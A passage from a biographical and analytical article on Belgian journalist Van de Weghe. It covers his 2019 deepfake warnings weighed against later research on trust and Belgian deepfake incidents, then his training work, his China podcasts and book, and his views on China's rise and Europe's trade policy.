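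Alarm about deepfakes can itself mislead people. In 2021 Dutch members of parliament held a video call with a man posing as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Several media outlets reported that he was a deepfake, but the pranksters behind the call said they had used only make-up and his resemblance to Volkov. Neurink's thesis *Framing van deepfakes in de media en de casus van imitatie-Leonid Volkov* (2024) uses the episode as its case study of how the media present deepfakes.

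A British experiment gives better evidence about how deepfakes affect viewers. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University, who described it in Good Authority, recruited 2,005 people who resembled the country's voting-age population in gender, age and education. They asked the participants how much they trusted news on social media, then showed each person one of three versions of Jordan Peele's fake Obama video. The shortest lasted four seconds and contained only an insult to Donald Trump. A 26-second version included the whole fake statement but stopped before Peele appeared, while the full video went on to show him and reveal that the statement was fake.

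The two deceptive versions were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had insulted Trump. But on average, 36% of those who saw a deceptive version were unsure whether he had, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. Those who were unsure also trusted news on social media less afterwards, even when the researchers allowed for how much they had trusted it before.

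Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the experiment is good evidence that deceptive editing causes uncertainty. It is weaker evidence that uncertainty causes distrust, because researchers cannot assign uncertainty at random, and the unsure participants may have differed from the others in some other way. The experiment also lacked a group that saw no deepfake.

The experiment supports Van de Weghe's fear more than his advice. He had written in May 2019 that fakes could "further erode and undermine public trust in journalism", and Vaccari and Chadwick found signs of something similar. But he advised people to start from distrust, which Vaccari and Chadwick saw as the harm. They warned of a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust leads to cynicism, and cynical people take less care over what they share.

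Van Damme made the objection explicitly, though not in reply to him. "Simply distrusting what might be false doesn't get us anywhere either," she told LCL. Most false information comes from people who do not know it is false, and she admitted that a fake picture of Pope Francis had briefly fooled her too. She worried that people would also grow suspicious of reliable reporting. She thought it more important to build trust in journalism than scepticism towards disinformation, because "the last thing we want is a generation of cynics."

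Van de Weghe could answer that he meant people should distrust anonymous clips, not newsrooms that check them. That would be sensible advice, but in the published highlights he did not say whom to trust instead. His employer, VRT, now tries to encourage both scepticism and trust. It has published fact-checks since 2020 and teaches the public to check images for themselves, while presenting trust and transparency as central to its news. Van Damme may be involved, since a woman of the same name works in VRT's innovation department, according to VRT's *De collega's*.

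His point about confirmation bias makes general distrust look even less promising. People who accept agreeable clips without checking them will probably go on believing what suits them and call the rest fake. AlgoSoc's essay *Not Just Fake News* (2026) makes this argument about deepfakes and political polarisation. It also cites experiments and field studies in which people who had seen deepfakes found genuine news less credible. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in Stanford CIS's *Technology created deepfakes—does it have a way to stop them, too?*, likewise worried that awareness of deepfakes might make people easier to manipulate.

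### How people have used deepfakes

Political deepfakes have been more varied, and on the whole less persuasive, than many people expected in 2019. AlgoSoc lists a fake video of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky announcing a surrender, and invented scandals about Bollywood stars during India's 2024 election. In the same election, politicians used the technology to address voters in languages they did not speak, much as Van de Weghe had imagined for films. According to the studies AlgoSoc reviews, deepfakes do not necessarily mislead people more than a false written story or a real picture taken out of context.

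Belgium had a prominent case in March 2026, when manipulated photos and videos of Crown Princess Elisabeth circulated on Facebook. VRT covered it on 28 March in De Hert's *Deepfakevideo's van kroonprinses Elisabeth circuleren op Facebook, het Paleis neemt nodige maatregelen* (2026). The material came from a fake profile, and the palace reported it to have it removed, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Target Belgian Crown Princess Elisabeth* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary. It is unclear who ran the profile or why. Money is one possible motive. Elmas (2025) reported in *Proliferation of AI tools drives wave of British royal deepfakes* that experts thought a wave of similar fakes about the British royal family was meant to earn advertising revenue.

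The case fits his premise that almost anyone can get access to the tools. It supports his fears about public trust less strongly, because the palace recognised the fakes and there is no sign that they made Belgians doubt genuine news.

In October the newspaper *De Standaard* found fake nude images of the princess, her mother Queen Mathilde and two Belgian politicians, Melissa Depraetere and Ludivine Dedonder. According to EconoTimes' *Belgian Palace Seeks Removal of AI-Generated Nude Images of Royals* (2026), Depraetere said that such images can destroy lives, and Dedonder planned to file a complaint. Belgium's Institute for the Equality of Women and Men treats digitally undressing someone as voyeurism and distributing the result as a separate offence. It also warns that ordinary photos posted online are enough to make such images, which supports Van de Weghe's claim that anyone can become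 a victim. Women in public roles are especially at risk, according to the University of Groningen's *What is real and what is fake, and does it even matter?* (2026).

These images expose a gap in his argument. A fake nude can humiliate its victim even if every viewer knows it is fake, so more distrust would not help her. Criminal law and quick removal might help, but the remedies he suggested to nexxworks do not involve prosecutors or platforms.

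His advice works much better against fraud, because people lose little by distrusting a stranger who asks for money and may avoid a large loss. Swindlers posing as members of the Belgian royal family or as the King Baudouin Foundation approached business leaders and foreign officials for more than a year, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudsters posing as Belgian royals use deepfake technology to steal people's money*. One of them asked for money to free Belgian journalists supposedly held hostage in Syria. Most of the targets did not believe the story, though at least one sent money.

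Van de Weghe does not seem to have revised his position in public. The full title of his January 2020 talk to European broadcasters, *Staying on top of deep fakes – an opportunity*, sounds more hopeful than the interview, but it is poor evidence of a change of mind because he had already described good uses for synthetic media two months earlier. He is not known to have since addressed the research on trust or withdrawn his advice to start from distrust.

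## Training, lecturing and writing on AI and China since 2019

After Stanford, Van de Weghe returned to VRT. For a while he still drew on his fellowship, giving a talk on deepfakes and probably contributing to an online course on machine learning. By 2023 he had turned to the subject he now discusses most, China's technology and what Europe should do about it.

Van de Weghe's work in these years is better described as giving talks and training than as lecturing or research, since no university or institute is known to have employed him as a lecturer or researcher. Supernova calls him a "much sought-after speaker and moderator".

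### A machine learning course for journalists

"Introduction to Machine Learning" is a free online course released in 2020. JournalismAI, a project of the London School of Economics' journalism think tank Polis, made it with VRT News and with support from the Google News Initiative. The idea came from a JournalismAI survey the year before on how newsrooms used AI, in which most respondents said their staff urgently needed training in it.

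Google News Initiative's *Introduction to Machine Learning* gives the length as 35 minutes, or about five minutes a lesson, with a quiz at the end. The seven lessons cover:

1. how machine learning enters journalists' private and working lives;
2. where it fits within AI as a whole;
3. what distinguishes its main approaches;
4. when it might solve a reporter's problem;
5. how training works, step by step;
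6. what bias is and how to avoid it;
7. the main points again, with further reading.

JournalismAI's *Training* counts only the first six as modules, presumably because the last is a round-up.

A follow-up course, which JournalismAI made with the Ukrainian data journalism agency Texty, illustrates the fifth lesson. In 2018 Texty had used machine learning to find illegal amber mines in satellite pictures. To do similar work, reporters first label a set of pictures as showing a mine or not. A program then adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The reporters test it on labelled pictures it has not processed before, because a program can score well on familiar ones by memorising them. If it passes, they run it on the remaining pictures and check what it finds. The choice of training pictures can introduce bias. If every mine in them lies in a pine forest, the program may identify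 pine forests as mines.

*When newsrooms collaborate with AI* (Dieudonné, 2020) reports that more than 62,000 journalists had taken the introductory course, in 17 languages, by 7 December 2020. Dieudonné, who worked for Google, did not say how many had finished. That is still a large audience for a course less than a year old. In 35 minutes, a reporter can learn the vocabulary and some good questions to ask, but not how to investigate an algorithm, which Van de Weghe had wanted more journalists to do.

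His part in the course is uncertain. A profile on the contacts site Mesh, apparently compiled by software, credits him with co-designing it, but no other known source does. The profile is unreliable in places. It says he lives in California while crediting him with a programme about Belgium's face masks during the pandemic, and it lists VRT's documentary series *Pano* as a film. Mattia Peretti, who managed JournalismAI, announced the course on Google's blog as *Helping journalists understand the power of machine learning*. In its own version of the announcement, JournalismAI thanked the researcher Nick Diakopoulos, the Quartz AI Studio and Jarno Koponen of the Finnish broadcaster Yle, but named nobody at VRT.

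Still, the claim is plausible, because VRT cannot have had many journalists who had just spent a year studying AI at Stanford, and he was already arguing for AI education. "Co-designed" could mean anything from writing the lessons to commenting on a draft.

### Schools, broadcasters and face masks

VRT also makes EDUbox, a series of teaching kits for schools that included one on AI by 2019. The kits began as physical boxes with a few digital extras. During the pandemic, VRT decided to make them fully digital, working with partners including the research institute imec and Mediawijs, the Flemish centre for media literacy.

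VRT has had to keep revising the kits. In May 2023 it added a section on deepfakes to the kit on fake news. That November it updated the AI kit to cover generative AI, according to an answer published by Vlaams Parlement, the Flemish parliament, and a second update was under way when the answer appeared. VRT also presented the AI kit to teachers at a study day listed by Onderwijs Vlaanderen, the Flemish education authority. This is close to what Van de Weghe wanted schools to do, but there is no evidence that he worked on the kits.

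Van de Weghe spoke at the European Broadcasting Union's Production Technology Seminar on 28 January 2020. His listeners were probably mostly people who run studios and technical systems. They were a useful audience because they would install any software for signing or checking video.

He then returned to reporting. The Mesh profile credits him with a *Pano* documentary about Belgium's shortage of face masks during the Covid-19 crisis. This was probably the investigation described in VRT NWS's *Belgium destroyed millions of face coverings in 2015-18*, which does not name the reporters, though *Pano* may have made more than one programme about masks.

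Belgium had stockpiled tens of millions of masks under a 2006 pandemic plan. Some deteriorated in poor storage, and others passed their use-by date. In 2015 the authorities burned five million FFP2 masks, which filter the air the wearer breathes in. They kept the surgical masks in a barracks until 2018, when the site was up for sale and destroying the masks was cheaper than moving them. The journalists found that the health minister, Maggie De Block, had ordered the destruction without anyone checking whether the masks still worked. VRT had some surviving masks tested, and they still worked. Experts suggested that the stock could have saved lives in the first wave.

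The tests show that it was a mistake to destroy the masks without checking them, but not how many would have worked in 2020, because the surviving masks may have been in better condition than the rest. The failure to replace the stock is the more serious charge, and it does not depend on the tests.

### From deepfakes to geopolitics

In September 2023 Van de Weghe and his VRT colleague Veerle De Vos started *China voorbij de muur* ("China beyond the wall"), a monthly podcast about how the Chinese think and live and how China affects people in Belgium. By early May 2026 it had 32 episodes, roughly one a month (VRT NWS, 2026). Techorama, a conference for software developers, calls the podcast "award-winning" without naming the award.

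VRT NWS's *China voorbij de muur* also covers subjects other than technology. In February 2024 the presenters discussed what China had learned from three years of Covid, and Horsten, one of the guests, spoke about the generation that had been raised during very fast growth and now feared for its jobs. The episodes listed for 2025 include discussions of pressure on LGBTQ+ people, whether China was colonising Africa and whether Europe was losing the innovation race.

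*China's technological advance*, from Flanders-China, introduces an episode on DeepSeek, flying cars, AI diagnosis and "dark factories", which need so few workers that they can run with the lights off. Five guests joined the presenters to discuss whether Europe should compete with China, block it or cooperate with it.

The podcast also included the Chinese government's perspective, with the Chinese ambassador to Belgium, Fei Shengchao, as its guest in August 2025. Van de Weghe and De Vos (2025), in *VRT NWS sprak met Chinese ambassadeur*, used the headline to report his prediction that reunification with Taiwan would certainly come and was only a matter of time.

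Van de Weghe has also been a curator at the Wintercircus in Ghent since January 2024, according to Fonds Pascal Decroos. Another curator is Peter Hinssen, a technology entrepreneur who co-founded nexxworks, the company that interviewed Van de Weghe about deepfakes in 2019. The city's development company leased the restored building for 75 years to TENT, a consortium of local entrepreneurs around the employers' organisation Voka. Stad Gent's *Ondernemers bundelen krachten in TENT voor uitbating Wintercircus* (2023) reported that TENT wanted to make it a "temple of technology". The building reopened in 2024, and Visit Gent's *Winter Circus* describes start-ups in the old workshops, an auditorium for lectures and a concert hall in the basement. The curators' role is less clear, but they presumably help to choose the speakers and subjects.

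The post brings him close to the technology businesses that would gain from the European industrial policy he recommends. That is useful to know when weighing his advice, though it does not make the advice wrong.

His other podcast is *Fixing Europe*. Techorama's *How 5000 years of history is shaping the AI era* (2026) lists him as a co-host, but little is known about the podcast beyond its title.

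### *Terug naar China*

His book *Terug naar China* ("Back to China") took several years, and he returned to the country several times to research it. Fonds Pascal Decroos awarded him €5,800 for the book on 8 December 2022, more than twice its grant for his first Chinese series in 2003.

The book's publication date is uncertain. The Belgian bookseller Acco lists it as 15 April 2025, naming Borgerhoff & Lamberigts as the publisher and giving a subtitle about 75 years of the People's Republic, an anniversary that fell in October 2024. Booksellers often copy such dates from a publisher's advance notice and don't update them when a book is late. Acco's description also places the book twelve years after his posting ended in September 2012. A revised description from the Dutch bookshop Hoeksteen Boekhandel has "thirteen years", and "more than twenty years" since his first trip. This suggests the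 book came out in the second half of 2025, although that is only an inference from a blurb. It was out by May 2026, when Techorama called it a bestseller.

BenCham Beijing, a Benelux chamber of commerce, advertised a webinar on the book, organised with Belgian and Luxembourg chambers across Asia. According to its summary, Van de Weghe travels from African mining towns to Taiwan and from Siberia to Silicon Valley to trace China's influence. According to the darker Dutch blurbs, Xi Jinping's control is "totalitarian", China misuses its technology to extend its influence, and Taiwan is a ticking time bomb.

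He sounded calmer about Taiwan when he spoke to Michiels in June 2026. He did not expect an invasion, because a war would badly damage China's economy and image. He thought Beijing would instead slowly strangle the island economically, and that it could wait until 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic.

### Why China rose

Van de Weghe told Michiels that Europeans oversimplify China's success by attributing it to government money for a few industries. China also built roads and industrial zones, created an "impressive ecosystem" for AI and robotics and, perhaps most important, spent heavily on education for many years. The engineers and computer scientists it trained made its "technological lead" possible. He said Flemish politicians had called for more science education for years, yet Flanders still struggled to find enough local doctoral candidates.

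China is close to the overall lead in AI but does not hold it. As of late 2026, American companies make the strongest models available to the public, but the best models that anyone can download are Chinese.

Van de Weghe was talking about more than AI, and the evidence for his view is stronger in manufacturing. His examples were the solar panels on Belgian roofs, phones and the growing number of Chinese cars on the road. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. Chinese factories also installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though some of those robots were foreign.

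Economic research mostly supports him on subsidies, though China's subsidies are very large. In *Red Ink*, DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) estimated that China spent at least 1.73% of its national income on industrial policy in 2019, including direct subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and other support, compared with 0.39% for the United States.

The money seems to have done more to expand industries than to make companies more productive. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) studied listed Chinese companies from 2007 to 2018 and found that subsidies tended to go to the less productive ones. Employment rose in the companies that received them, but productivity did not grow faster. *China's Industrial Policy* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2019) found that state support for shipbuilding greatly increased investment and China's share of the world market, but also left the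 industry fragmented, with idle shipyards.

Van de Weghe described the same pattern to Michiels. He said that many hundreds of Chinese factories were running at a loss, and that local governments kept subsidizing them because they could not risk losing the jobs. A factory that does not need to make a profit can keep its prices low, which puts heavy pressure on European competitors. Subsidies may therefore explain more of that pressure than they do of China's technical skill.

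Good evidence supports his point about skill. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot et al., 2021) projected that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Neither study measures how much of China's growth came from education. He also overstates the contrast with subsidies, because the state paid for most of the universities and roads too.

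He traced the argument further back in history in his talk at Techorama in Antwerp on 13 May 2026. According to the abstract, innovation in China "has never been accidental but strategic", with examples "from gunpowder to DeepSeek". Neither example fits well. Historians generally think that Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by accident, perhaps while looking for an elixir of life, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, not a government plan. Chinese rulers did later use gunpowder strategically, and the abstract's other claim, that China has repeatedly used technology to build and sustain power, is easier to defend.

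### Cameras and consent

Van de Weghe calls China an *overlegdictatuur*, a dictatorship that consults. He compared the government to an octopus with a huge number of arms, and told Michiels that hundreds of millions of cameras and AI let the Communist Party detect trouble very quickly and give way before people revolt. His example was the smog he had lived with in Beijing. Once the leaders saw that ordinary people would no longer accept the danger to their health, they began a planned and impressive greening of the economy.

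The example supports the idea of consultation better than the idea of surveillance. The government didn't need cameras to know that people in Beijing hated the smog, and its main plan against smog dates from 2013, before it had built most of its AI systems.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) provides better evidence by comparing government purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Local authorities bought more of it after protests. Where they had bought more, weather that usually brings people onto the streets led to less unrest. The companies that won the contracts then produced more software for commercial customers, so some of the AI ecosystem that Van de Weghe admires grew out of the surveillance he describes.

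That study shows that the technology helps to suppress protest, not that it provides early warning. In November 2022 people demonstrated against the Covid rules in many cities at once, despite the cameras. Van de Weghe accepted that the party misjudges some problems, such as rising youth unemployment. He saw real resentment among young people but doubted that it threatened the system.

### What Europe should do

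Van de Weghe estimates that Europe has at most five years to act. China still needs European customers, especially while American tariffs are high, but he expects markets in Africa and Asia to offer a full alternative by then. He did not explain how he reached the figure, which is a guess, though not an unreasonable one. Measured by total exports, the change is already well advanced. In 2024, according to Chinese customs, China exported about $587 billion of goods to the ten countries of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and about $516 billion to the European Union. But many ASEAN purchases are parts that factories there turn into goods for other markets, and few Asian or African countries can yet buy as many expensive cars as Europe does.

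His remedy is "radical reciprocity", in which Europe treats China as China treats Europe. Chinese companies would be welcome to build factories in Europe if they shared their technology, as Western companies did for years in China. Europeans would buy more European products, and European companies would stop moving research departments to China, which he called giving away their last trump card. He thought this would earn Europe more respect than its current, often rather submissive approach, because in his experience the Chinese respect only a strong partner.

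The EU brought a case against China at the World Trade Organization in 2018 over forced technology transfer, so it would now be demanding something close to what it had called unfair. China could also make its companies keep their best technology at home. Van de Weghe named competition between EU countries for Chinese investment as another obstacle. Until recently most of it went to Hungary, he said, and now it seemed to be Spain's turn. China's old policy worked partly because one government controlled access to the whole market.

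He does not want a complete break. He warned that hitting back hard enough to recover the industries Europe has lost would start an unprecedented trade war. He hopes for a "smart strategic alliance" that benefits both sides, but cautions Europeans against trusting China merely because Donald Trump's America has become erratic. "We confuse predictability with reliability," he told Michiels. He considers China predictable, but thinks Europe will notice very quickly when their interests no longer match.

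Events at the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia had shown this in October 2025. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned company, Beijing blocked exports from its factory in China, and European carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to stop production. China can be unpredictable too. In December 2022 it dropped most of its Covid restrictions almost overnight, after defending them for nearly three years.
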